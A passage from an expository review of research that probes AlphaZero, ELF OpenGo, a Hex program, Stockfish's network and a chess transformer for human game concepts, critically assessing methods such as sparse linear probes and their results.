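- **64,000 against 128,000 steps.** The later version judged much better which attacks would succeed. It could accept a sacrificed piece, defend, and win with the extra material. Kramnik saw less difference in endgames and quiet play. The published results for this pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, add up to only 80 games, so at least one number is probably wrong.

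Human beginners also learn what the pieces are worth before they learn when to give one up for an attack. Kramnik's comparison is good evidence that human concepts can describe how the program improved, but weaker evidence that the program used those concepts, because an expert looking for differences will naturally describe them in terms experts already use. The result would have been firmer if a second expert had read the games, or if Kramnik had been tested on whether he could tell the checkpoints apart from unlabelled games.

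Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, such as short sequences that win material, before it learned positional play, where the benefit comes many moves later. McGrath and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: early in training, the network spreads its probability over many moves, so the search considers many options but doesn't look far ahead. As the network learns to discard bad moves, the same number of simulations reaches further ahead.

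To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten sharp, tactical openings and ten quiet, positional ones, all balanced. Pairs of checkpoints played 1,000 games from each set, at about a second per move.

| Pairing and openings | Later version's wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 v 32,000 steps, tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 v 32,000 steps, positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
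| 128,000 v 64,000 steps, tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 v 64,000 steps, positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

The later version gained slightly more in tactical openings both times. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence, but it may be weaker than that. Counting draws as half a win, the first pair of scores is 89.1 per cent in tactical openings and 87.7 per cent in quiet ones, a difference that chance could easily produce in 1,000 games. The second pair, 70.6 and 67.0 per cent, is harder to attribute to chance, but it doesn't fit the theory well. If positional skill came later, quiet openings should have shown the larger gain in the later pairing. Quiet openings also lead to more draws, which can hide a difference in skill.

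### Human Go before the programs

AlphaGo Zero's self-taught networks predicted professional players' moves almost as often as a network trained to imitate people. Its 20-block network gave the professional's move the highest probability in 49.0 per cent of positions, and a larger network trained for 40 days did so in 51.3 per cent. A 20-block network trained on amateur human games did so in 54.3 per cent.

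The human-trained network was nevertheless a much weaker player, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting the winners of professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. Rating every game as even would give an error of 0.25. (One sentence in the paper gives the human-trained network the lower error, but the paper's table shows the opposite.) ELF OpenGo's agreement with professionals' moves levelled off at about 46 per cent after less than a tenth of its training, though it continued to get stronger.

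Facebook AI Research ran ELF OpenGo on 87,000 professional Go games from 1700 to 2018 and counted how often the players' moves matched its recommendations. For moves 60 to 120, agreement tended to rise over the three centuries and jumped suddenly in 2016. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, cite the same analysis but date the steep increase from 2017, when a program of this kind became publicly available, and suggest that players were copying it. Facebook AI Research is more cautious about the cause.

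Copying cannot explain the earlier rise, because there was no such program to copy. Most likely, generations of professionals gradually found better moves, and self-play found many of the same ones. This is some of the best behavioural evidence that the game itself favours particular ways of playing. But ELF OpenGo plays by rules that give White extra points for moving second, and professional games did not usually include this compensation until the twentieth century. Some old moves may have been right for the rules of their time, so part of the rise could reflect the change in rules.

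The trend also doesn't hold for every player or every stage of the game. Over his career, the nineteenth-century Japanese professional Honinbo Shusaku moved closer to ELF OpenGo's choices in the middle game but further from them in the opening. ELF OpenGo also doesn't recommend his most celebrated move.

### When the same move has different reasons

Matching moves are limited evidence of matching concepts, especially in the opening. Every self-play chess game starts from the same position, so the network trains repeatedly on the first few moves of popular openings. It could learn that the Berlin defence works without representing any of the reasons a grandmaster would give for it. Different moves don't rule out shared concepts either, since two grandmasters can understand the Ruy Lopez in the same way and still choose different replies.

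Positions designed to test for a concept give useful but inconclusive evidence about whether a program has it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, studied an AlphaZero-style program for Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to build a chain across the board wins. They built positions that the program could win only by playing the moves a particular human concept calls for. A program that fails such a test cannot use the concept in that position, but one that passes may still lack it, because in these tests it could find the same moves by simply blocking the opponent's nearly finished chain, which is a cruder idea. The program did better with some concepts than with others, which suggests that the particular concept made some difference.

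A good move may also come from calculation. Lovering and colleagues found that the Hex program passed these tests earlier in training with search than with its network alone. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move of its self-play games, so a joseki in those games might come from what the network had learned or from the search itself. The chess opening probabilities avoid this problem because McGrath and colleagues took them from the network without search. But the network had learned those probabilities by imitating the search, which it could do with or without the concepts people use to explain the same moves. Researchers need to examine the network's activations to find out which concepts it has.

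## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

Most later searches for human concepts inside self-play chess networks follow a method that McGrath and colleagues set out in November 2021. They wrote 209 chess concepts as computer functions and tested whether a simple formula could recover each concept's value from AlphaZero's activations, at every block of the network and at checkpoints throughout training. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a shorter, revised version of their study on 14 November 2022.

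### The concepts and the positions

Ninety-three of the concepts are scores from Stockfish 8, which still evaluated positions with hand-written rules. They fall under 13 headings: the total evaluation, material, imbalance (which includes a bonus for having two bishops), mobility, king safety, threats, space, passed pawns, and the quality of each side's pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Most headings have separate scores for each player and for the middle game and endgame. Some of the formulas are elaborate, such as the one for king safety, which counts the pieces attacking squares near the king, weights them by type, and adjusts for the pawns sheltering the king. McGrath and colleagues chose this version because a 2019 book by Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already compared AlphaZero's play with it.

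The researchers wrote the other 116 functions themselves. Many of these test whether a feature is on the board, such as a fork (one piece attacking two more valuable ones), a pinned knight, or a passed pawn, which no opposing pawn can stop. Others count features, such as isolated pawns. These concepts leave less room for disagreement than king safety does.

The positions came from 100,000 games picked at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human chess. After removing duplicates, the researchers sampled 100,000 positions to fit each probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they chose positions so that half contained the concept. Some concepts are rare, so the smallest of these training sets had about 50,000 positions.

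### How the probe works

A linear probe multiplies each of a block's 16,384 activations by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. McGrath and colleagues looked for the weights **w** and the constant *b* that make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + \lambda|b|$$

Here **z**<sub>*n*</sub> is the list of activations for position *n*, and *c<sub>n</sub>* is the concept's true value in that position. The first part is the average squared error over the *N* training positions. The second part is a penalty equal to λ times the total size of the weights and the constant. It pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. The researchers tried λ = 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 and kept the value that did best on positions set aside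 for choosing it. For yes-or-no concepts, they converted the sum into a number between 0 and 1 and used a λ of 0.01 or 0.1.

The probe was deliberately simple. A powerful probe could compute whether a queen can be captured from the locations of the pieces alone, so its success would reveal little about what AlphaZero's network had computed.

For concepts with a range of values, the probe's score on the test positions is

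$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where *ĉ<sub>m</sub>* is the probe's prediction for position *m* and *c̄* is the concept's average value. Suppose there are only four test positions, and Stockfish's scores for them average zero:

| Stockfish's score | Probe's prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | +1.5 | 0.25 | 4 |
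| +1 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 1 | 9 |

The errors add up to 1.5 and the distances to 14, so *r*² is 1 − 1.5/14, or about 0.89. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. At 0.75, the probe's typical error is half that of a probe that always predicts the average. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.8.

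McGrath and colleagues compared these scores with three baselines. The first was a probe on the raw input, which shows how well a simple formula can predict a concept from the board alone. The second was a probe on the untrained network. Even with random parameters, the network turns 7,616 input numbers into more than twice as many activations, which gives a probe more features to use. The third was a probe trained to predict random values, and it scored zero everywhere. The researchers fitted every probe the same way on the same positions, so they attribute any change in a concept's score between blocks or checkpoints to the network.

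### What the network encodes, when and where

McGrath and colleagues present their main results in charts they call what-when-where plots. Each plot shows the probe's score for a single concept at every block and at successive stages of training.

In many of the plots, the probe's score is low for the raw input and the untrained network, and it stays low until about 32,000 training steps. After that point in training, the score rises steeply across the network's early blocks and levels off by about the tenth. This is strong evidence against the most pessimistic prediction about alien concepts, that probes on a self-play network would do little better than probes on the raw board.

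Most surprisingly, the probes could predict Stockfish's total evaluation, which combines all the other Stockfish terms. The probe score for this concept began to rise after 16,000 training steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, it exceeded 0.75 after ten blocks of the network. The probes also accurately detected whether the player to move was in check and whether that player could capture the opponent's queen.

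McGrath and colleagues could also read mate threats from the network, meaning that the opponent could give checkmate at once if allowed to move next. The score for this concept kept rising through the whole network, whereas most others levelled off halfway. They conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, so the search doesn't do all the lookahead. They point out that training encourages this, since the network has to predict which move the search will choose. However, a network could also learn to recognise patterns typical of mate threats without representing the opponent's move. Deciding between these explanations requires experiments that change the activations.

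Probes read other concepts poorly or not at all, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. One was the number of a player's pawns on the same colour of square as that player's only bishop. This counts somewhat against the natural abstraction hypothesis, because pawn structure changes slowly and so should be something that separate learners share. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the probe is at fault rather than the network. There are usually more pawns than any other type of piece, so information about them may be spread over more activations, and the penalty discourages a probe from using many.

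In a well-trained network, probes could read a few concepts in the early blocks but less well in later ones. The clearest cases were Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance. Material began to show this pattern after about 100,000 training steps, and probes could no longer read imbalance in the last block.

### How the penalty affects the scores

The plots for material show how much the penalty matters. Besides Stockfish's material score, the researchers tested the count taught to beginners, which gives 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A probe could read one player's total anywhere in the network, even from the raw input. It could read the difference between the two players' totals only after training, and more easily in deeper blocks.

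But a linear probe could also calculate the difference exactly from the raw input, by giving every square where a piece can stand a weight equal to that piece's value. The absolute values of the weights for both sides would add up to 2,656, so even with λ at 0.003 the penalty would be about 8. A probe that always predicts the average has no penalty, and its error is the variance of the concept, which is about 4 if the two players' totals typically differ by two pawns. Minimizing the combined error and penalty therefore means giving up much of the accuracy. One player's total falls from 39 points at the start of a game to a handful in some endgames, so its variance is far larger, and an accurate probe has a lower combined loss despite the penalty.

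The rising score for material difference therefore doesn't mean that the network computed something hard to get from the board. McGrath and colleagues conclude only that the trained network stores the difference compactly. The penalty also favors large activations over small ones, because a probe needs only a tenth of the weight to get the same effect from a 10 as from a 1. AlphaZero's activations can reach 15, while nearly all its inputs are 0 or 1. The published formula doesn't adjust for this difference in scale, which could account for some of the gap in scores between the raw input and the later blocks.

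Concepts such as mate threats are better evidence of learning than material is, because they can't be computed as a weighted sum of piece locations. If a linear probe can predict such a concept from AlphaZero's activations, the network must have computed part of it.

The penalty can also make a concept look weaker than it is. McGrath and colleagues imagine 64 activations, one for each square, that signal where the opponent's queen can be captured. Queens come under attack on some squares much more often than on others, so a penalised probe may use only the activations for the most common squares and miss the rest. The researchers acknowledge this fault and suggest several more sophisticated probes that might avoid it. They still consider some limit on the probe essential because there are so many activations.

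### The positions with the largest errors

The probe for Stockfish's total evaluation was good but imperfect, so McGrath and colleagues examined its largest errors. Using the probe at the tenth block of the fully trained network, they selected the 0.05 per cent of test positions with the largest errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12.

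The researchers attribute this to differences in how the two programs search. Stockfish extends its search until a series of captures is over, so its evaluation formula doesn't need to account for a queen that is about to be captured. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange and use the network's evaluation, which would be badly wrong if it didn't reflect the coming capture. The probe seems to have picked up information in AlphaZero's network that the queen could be captured, which Stockfish's score left out.

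This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint that the researchers examined, so they didn't search for one that gave a compelling result. But 12 positions is a small sample, and the result would be more informative with a count of how often a queen can be captured in positions where the probe does well. The two versions of the study also describe the positions differently. The first says that White could often take the queen without any exchange, while the journal version says that every capture was part of an exchange.

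The errors also suggest that the probe found AlphaZero's own evaluation, or something close to it, rather than a copy of Stockfish's. The two evaluations agree in most positions but differ when a queen is hanging. Both programs estimate who is winning, so a high score is to be expected for any two strong players, whatever concepts they use.

### Which concepts predict AlphaZero's evaluations

A readable concept may have no effect on the network's output, so McGrath and colleagues also worked in the other direction. Instead of predicting concepts from activations, they predicted the network's expected result *v* from concepts:

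$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k + b\right)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and +1, the same range as *v*. The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions at each checkpoint, and the weights showed which concepts were associated with a high evaluation at that stage.

The first regression used only the differences between the two sides' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, in positions where at least one of these numbers differed. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the value of a piece in pawns. By 128,000 training steps, these values were close to those taught in chess books. AlphaZero must have learned from its own games roughly how much each piece helps to win.

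*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) reports similar piece values for Stockfish 14.1, both from its hand-written formula and from the neural network that newer versions use. People tuned the hand-written formula, so its agreement with chess books is weaker evidence than AlphaZero's. AlphaZero's piece values are some of the best evidence in the AlphaZero study that the game leads different players to the same idea. However, they are averages over many positions, so two players could agree on them and still disagree about most particular trades.

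McGrath and colleagues then used six of Stockfish's broader terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They rescaled each term by how much it varies so that the weights were comparable. Material mattered early, while king safety, threats and mobility became important only from about 32,000 steps, when their probe scores also rose sharply. Kramnik saw much the same order when he compared games from successive checkpoints. Imbalance hardly mattered at any stage, which fits its disappearance from the last block.

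The exact timing is less certain. In the first version of the study, the network began to use material at 16,000 steps, and space appeared late with a low weight. In the journal version, which reports averages over three training runs, material and space were both detectable by 2,000 steps. In both versions, material came before king safety.

These weights describe a pattern in the network's output, not how the network produces it. A network that had learned only to estimate each side's chances of giving checkmate would still prefer positions with an extra queen, so the regression would give the queen a high weight. Overlap between concepts also makes the weights harder to interpret. A player with more pieces usually has more mobility, so the regression has to divide the weight between the two.

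### Later studies with open networks

McGrath and colleagues ran their probes on a second AlphaZero training run and got matching plots. This check is useful because the openings AlphaZero played most often had differed considerably between runs. Outside researchers could not repeat the work on AlphaZero itself.

In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) studied Leela Chess Zero instead of AlphaZero. They chose a family of its networks with the same 20-block design as AlphaZero and probed 12 checkpoints for eight yes-or-no concepts: being in check, checkmate threats, a material advantage, threats to either queen, doubled pawns on either side, and open files that both players' rooks contest. They used random labels as a control. The networks learned to represent check first and threats to the queens soon afterwards. Pawn concepts were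 more readable in the earlier blocks.

Hammersborg and Strümke report a "striking similarity" to the AlphaZero results, but they judged it from the plots, without a numerical measure, and couldn't match Leela's checkpoints to AlphaZero's training steps. Their eight concepts include none of Stockfish's scores, so the results for the total evaluation and the three fading terms still need an independent test. The replication does show that human concepts can be read from a program other than DeepMind's.

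Hammersborg and Strümke had already tried the method on two small self-play programs, one for a 4-by-5 board and one for a 6-by-6 board, in *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022). Both programs came to represent threats to the opponent's queen. But the network for the smaller board represented being in check only weakly, even though it drew almost all its games, which is the correct result on that board with best play. Check is one of the first things a human beginner has to learn. The researchers expected a strong representation because check limits which moves are legal, and they suspect that the small board made this less important.

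On the 6-by-6 board, probes could read material advantage and mate threats from the network before it had any training. The researchers think this is because the network's shortcut connections carry information about the board past each layer. Without the comparison with an untrained network, both concepts would have looked learned.

### Readable concepts that make little difference

A probe may succeed because the network represents something that accompanies the concept rather than the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues say they cannot distinguish these cases. The random-value control doesn't help, because random values have no accompanying features. Lovering and colleagues used a tougher control in their study of Hex. They kept the true labels but scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, then measured how much better the probe did on the original boards.

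Pálsson and Björnsson's *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024) measured how much a readable concept contributes to a program's strength. They retrained Stockfish's neural network six times, each time removing every training position that contained one concept. Each retrained version then played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the positions, and the Elo points it lost measure the concept's importance.

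| Concept missing from training | Elo points lost |
|---|---|
| Only one player has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one player has two bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one player has two rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one player has two knights | 10.0 |
| Each player has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 |

The margins of error are about 4 points either way, so the last result could be zero. Chess books also rate a pair of bishops well above a pair of knights, but probes on the full network detect the two pairs almost equally well. Across the six concepts, the correlation between a linear probe's accuracy and the concept's importance was 0.69. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one did not improve the correlation.

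Removing the less important concepts from training barely changed how well probes could detect them, which counts against the usual interpretation of probes. Probes could detect that only one side had two knights about as well in a network that had never seen such a position as in one that had. They must have been using information about the pieces that the network carries for other reasons.

The loss of accuracy after a concept's removal was a better guide to its importance, with a correlation of 0.83 for linear probes and 0.92 for probes that were themselves small neural networks. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only six concepts, and removing positions may also prevent a network from learning related concepts. The comparison also requires retraining, which takes little compute for Stockfish's small network but would take far more for AlphaZero. Still, the study undermines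 any argument that a network relies on a concept just because a probe for it scores highly.

### Human games as test positions

The test positions came from human games, so the AlphaZero scores are weak evidence about positions that people rarely reach. McGrath and colleagues had good reason to use a fixed set. Positions from AlphaZero's own games would have changed as it improved, and a rising score could then have come from either the network or easier positions. But a fixed set can also be built from self-play. Hammersborg and Strümke had no archive of human games for their small boards, so they pooled self-play games from all their checkpoints and added random moves for variety. They still found most of the concepts they looked for. Their four concepts were simple, though, and the same test with king safety or mobility on a full-sized board would be more informative.

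### When a formula stands in for a human idea

McGrath and colleagues use Stockfish 8's formulas in place of human judgement on subtle matters such as king safety. They admit that the choice of Stockfish 8 is arbitrary, since other engines and later versions evaluate positions differently. They also accept that low probe scores for such concepts are hard to interpret. The network may not represent the threats in a position, or it may represent all of them but weigh them differently from Stockfish. Their evidence favours the second explanation, because probes predict specific threats, such as the capture of a queen, much better than they predict Stockfish's overall score for threats.

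Stockfish provides a good test of the formulas because its developers added a neural network in version 12, and the engine gained 80 Elo points. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) compared that network with the old hand-written formula on 100,000 positions. A weighted sum of the old terms accounted for less than half the variation in the network's evaluations. King safety was one of the terms on which the two differed most, with a measured contribution of 0.086 to the hand-written evaluation and only 0.019 to the network's.

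The researchers examined positions where the network and the formula favoured opposite sides. The formula often exaggerated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately. The network's assessment was more realistic, and a grandmaster would probably agree with it. In this case, disagreement with the formula was a sign that the network captured the human concept better, so these numbers alone could mislead a reader into thinking that it neglects the king.

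The study also weakens one of McGrath and colleagues' explanations, which linked AlphaZero's ability to detect immediate threats to its training to predict moves. Stockfish's network only evaluates positions, yet it detects forks, attacks on the king and pawns about to promote. Training on moves may encourage this ability, but it isn't necessary.

Researchers still use the old terms because they are free, fast to compute and cover many aspects of chess. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), for example, tracks them across the layers of another chess network. Some of the trends have no clear explanation, and the paper suggests that interpreting them would take deeper chess expertise.

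### Why a fading score is ambiguous

Probes predict Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance less accurately from the later blocks of AlphaZero's network. This may mean that the network starts with human concepts and then moves to non-human ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) interprets falling probe accuracy in the deeper layers of a chess transformer this way.

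McGrath and colleagues offer two more ordinary explanations. The network may discard the information after using it to calculate something else, or keep it in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

Pálsson and Björnsson showed in 2024 that a linear probe's accuracy can fall even when the network still holds the information. They trained an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it. It compressed the 768 numbers describing a chess position into 32 and learned to rebuild the position almost perfectly. During training, they probed the narrow layer for two simple facts: whether White had a queen, and whether a white queen stood on its starting square. The linear probe's accuracy on this layer peaked and then fell, while its accuracy on the reconstructed position was either still rising or already perfect. The network builds the reconstruction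 from those 32 numbers alone, so they must have contained the information throughout, and only its form had changed. A probe that was itself a small neural network detected the information much more reliably.

AlphaZero has less need to compress because its 16,384 activations per block give it much more room. But because of the penalty on the AlphaZero probes, a score can also fall if the network spreads a concept over more activations without losing any of it.

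Some concepts become harder to read over the course of training, as well as in later blocks. McGrath and colleagues note that Stockfish's threats score became easier to read as AlphaZero got stronger, then harder. That resembles Olah's curve, in which concepts become recognisable as a system approaches human ability and alien beyond it. However, the probing score for Stockfish's total evaluation levelled off and stayed high. The plain difference in material became easier to read in the later blocks, while Stockfish's more elaborate version became harder. AlphaZero's network evidently kept the basic concept of material while Stockfish's refinement of it faded.

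Probes stop getting better at predicting most of the 209 concepts at about the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 blocks. McGrath and colleagues think that the later blocks either choose the move or compute features missing from their list. Probes for named concepts cannot distinguish between these possibilities, so the plateau leaves a bigger gap in the evidence than the fading of some concepts does.

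## Probes in Go and Hex, and in networks trained on human or engine data

The AlphaZero study leaves open whether probes can read human concepts from self-play networks in other games, and whether self-play makes any difference. A network trained on human games might encode human concepts better, because people used those concepts to choose the moves in its training data. If it encodes them no better, the concepts probably come more from the game than from the data, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

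### Go terms in reviewers' comments

Go players use many words that nobody has turned into a formula, such as *sente*, which roughly means having the initiative, and *aji*, the possibilities left in a position. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used people's comments on positions instead of formulas. They took about 10,000 games with move-by-move English comments from the Go Teaching Ladder, where volunteers reviewed weaker players' games from 1994 to 2016. The 9,524 games on full-sized boards have 458,182 comments, with a median length of 14 words.

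The researchers chose the 30 Go terms that appear most often in the comments. For each term, they used a probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment on a position contained that term. As a control, they ran the same test on 60 ordinary words, such as *the* and *better*. They also wrote rules to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls directly on the board.

They probed two networks. One had learned to imitate people from 228,000 games and played at the level of a strong amateur. The other was ELF OpenGo, the self-play program that beat top professionals. For each term, they fitted a probe at every layer, including the raw board, and reported the best layer's score. The score is the probability that the probe rates a random position whose comment contains the term above a random one whose comment doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

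| Term | Rough meaning | Human-trained network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pincer | attack on a stone that approaches a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki | standard corner sequence | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Fuseki | the opening | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Ko | repeating capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Moyo | sphere of influence | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reading | calculating a sequence | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Thickness | strength of a group | 0.70 | 0.74 |
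| Atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Overplay | overly aggressive move | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Territory | controlled empty space | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Sente | the initiative | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Aji | possibilities left in a position | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Shape | quality of a group's arrangement | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Force | requiring an immediate response | 0.58 | 0.58 |
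| Up | towards the centre | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| *Average of all 30 terms* | | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Learning from human games gave no advantage. ELF OpenGo scored higher on 24 of the 30 terms, the human-trained network on two, and they tied on four. But the gap is small, and Tomlin and colleagues don't attribute it to self-play, because the networks also differ in architecture, input and strength. For example, the human-trained network's input marks how many free points each group of stones has, while ELF OpenGo's contains recent moves. A human-trained network as strong as ELF OpenGo might have matched or outscored it.

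Across the terms, the two networks' scores have a correlation of 0.97, but much of it probably comes from both networks having to predict the same comments, rather than from similar representations of Go. For example, the word *up* has so many everyday uses that no network could predict it well. The three highest-scoring terms all belong to the opening, which a probe can recognise from how few stones are on the board. One of the control words, *opponents*, scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than nearly all the Go terms.

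The low scores are just as hard to interpret, because reviewers often leave out what both players can see, such as an atari, and sometimes discuss things that never happened in the game. A score of 0.66 for territory is therefore weak evidence of how well ELF OpenGo represents territory. As a group, the Go terms were still much easier to predict than the control words, and they were easier to predict from the trained human-imitating network than from an untrained copy.

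Probes detected the four board patterns almost perfectly, with average scores of 0.96 and 0.98, and did best in the early layers of both networks. They predicted the terms from the comments best in the middle and later layers, although in ELF OpenGo the scores for these terms fell in the final layers. Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the comments describe abstract features that the networks have to compute.

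Ladders were the hardest of the four patterns to detect in both networks, though they were easier to detect in ELF OpenGo than in the human-trained network, which often misplayed them. Training on thousands of human games containing ladders evidently didn't solve the problem, which supports the earlier suggestion that the difficulty lies in the design of these networks.

### Nine concepts in Hex

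Lovering and colleagues studied Hex using both probes and tests of play, so their study can also show whether a program acts on a concept. They used an AlphaZero-style program that Andy Jones had trained on a 9-by-9 board, and examined its eight-layer network at 21 checkpoints.

The nine Hex concepts come from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's stones share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent fills one, the player fills the other and connects the stones. Six others are larger connecting patterns, connections to the edge and two kinds of ladder. The remaining two concern cells that a player should leave alone. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already.

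For each concept, the researchers built 2,500 boards by placing the pattern somewhere and adding enemy stones at random. The boards without the concept had the same stones, but the pattern's stones were scattered. Unlike the AlphaZero probes, this method doesn't rely on human games for test positions, although boards of random stones may not resemble anything in the program's training.

Probes detected all nine concepts better on these boards than on the scrambled control boards. The best layer for detecting a concept depended on how soon the concept mattered. Probes detected a bridge best in the final layers when completing it would win the game, and in the middle layers when it was only one link in an unfinished chain. Networks with two and four layers showed the same pattern.

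Lovering and colleagues suggest two explanations. Recognizing that a bridge wins requires looking at the whole board, which may take more layers, or information that decides the next move may be stored closer to the output. They see a similar pattern in AlphaZero, where probes detect check best in deeper blocks and material imbalance best in earlier ones. If the last layers mostly hold information needed for the next move, long-term human concepts should be weaker there, even in a network that relies on them.

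### Whether search finds a concept first

The program started passing the tests of play about halfway through training, first with search and later with its network alone. Its play began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers concepts and the network then learns them as it is trained to predict the search's moves.

This order is plausible, but "discovers" may be too strong, since the search can pass these tests by calculation alone. The network cannot calculate this way, so it has to learn which reply each arrangement of stones requires, and the concept may form only then. The timing is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers counted a rise of 5 per cent above the starting level as the first improvement and had to compare rises on two different scales.

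They also checked whether the network spent early training learning which cells are neighbours. Its first layer receives the board as a plain list of cells, so the network has to learn the layout from play. The layout became visible in the first layer's weights at about the same time as the other concepts, and only after play had started to improve. The network doesn't seem to have learned simple concepts first and then built harder ones on them.

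### Moves into dead cells

By the end of training, the program used all seven connecting concepts to win games. But in a quarter of the tests for cells to avoid, it still made moves that could not affect the result. Probes could detect dead and captured cells, though less well than most of the other concepts. This is the study's clearest case of the network encoding a concept, at least partly, without the program consistently acting on it.

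The likely reason is that training rewards winning regardless of how many moves it takes, so filling a dead cell carries no penalty once the game is decided. In one position Black could finish the game at once, but the search usually favoured a move that delayed the win by a turn. In another, 49 of 100 continuations took more moves than necessary.

Human players learn to avoid dead cells because a wasted move can lose a close game. The tests allowed the program to fill a dead cell at any later point in the game, including after its win was certain. A fairer test would count only the moves it wasted while the result was still open. If there were few, the program would differ from people in which moves it avoids, but it might still recognize dead cells perfectly well.

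Lovering and colleagues didn't check whether the program misplays the same boards that the probes misclassify, so the probes and the tests of play show only that the program's encoding and use of concepts improve over roughly the same period.

### Stockfish's network

Stockfish's neural network offers a comparison within chess because it learns to evaluate positions from engine-generated data. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson probed it for the terms of Stockfish's old hand-written formula. They took their 100,000 positions from data generated by Leela Chess Zero, so this study doesn't depend on human games either.

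The probes covered only the network's input and the output of its first hidden layer, because the network then splits into eight branches and uses only one of them, depending on how many pieces remain. Every term was easier to read from the first layer's output than from the input. Since the input format already describes the board in detail, this improvement shows that the network learned something about these terms.

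Scores generally rose more for terms that mattered more to the network's evaluation. The score for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation of endgames that are hard to win despite extra material, rose more than fourfold, while the score for "space" barely rose. The researchers measured importance by how much each term helped to predict the network's evaluation, averaged over all combinations with the other terms. Material came first with 0.41 and winnable second with 0.19, while space had 0.002.

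The probes' accuracy also depended on the stage of the game. They could predict material at every stage, and they predicted passed pawns and "winnable" better as pieces left the board. They predicted king safety and threats poorly at most stages, probably as much because of flaws in the old formulas as flaws in the network.

Stockfish's network therefore encodes human concepts without having learned by self-play. It is far smaller than AlphaZero's and doesn't predict moves. These differences make the networks' agreement on material more impressive, but they also make it impossible to trace any gap in the scores to the training data.

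### A transformer tested on Chess960

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, by Semyon Lomasov and colleagues, gives the most pessimistic account of human concepts in a chess network. They studied an 18-layer transformer with 270 million parameters that learned from Stockfish's evaluations and plays at grandmaster level without search. They conclude that its early layers represent chess much as people do, but that its deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations.

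The researchers took their standard positions from the Strategic Test Suite, a set of 1,500 that experts had labelled by theme, and used six of the themes. They also collected 240 positions, 40 per theme, from strong players' games of Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank and so makes memorised openings useless. Experts rated above 2200 labelled these positions.

The researchers used three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. The first was a concept vector, which had to score positions with the concept higher than positions without it. The second was a logistic regression, which labelled each position as having the concept or not. Both read the activations at a single token, the one from which the network computes its output. The third was a small neural network that read all 79 tokens. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the first two methods after training on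 standard positions.

| Concept | Concept vector, standard chess | Concept vector, Chess960 | Logistic regression, standard chess | Logistic regression, Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing the a-, b- and c-pawns | 83.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 72.5 |
| Advancing the f-, g- and h-pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.2 |
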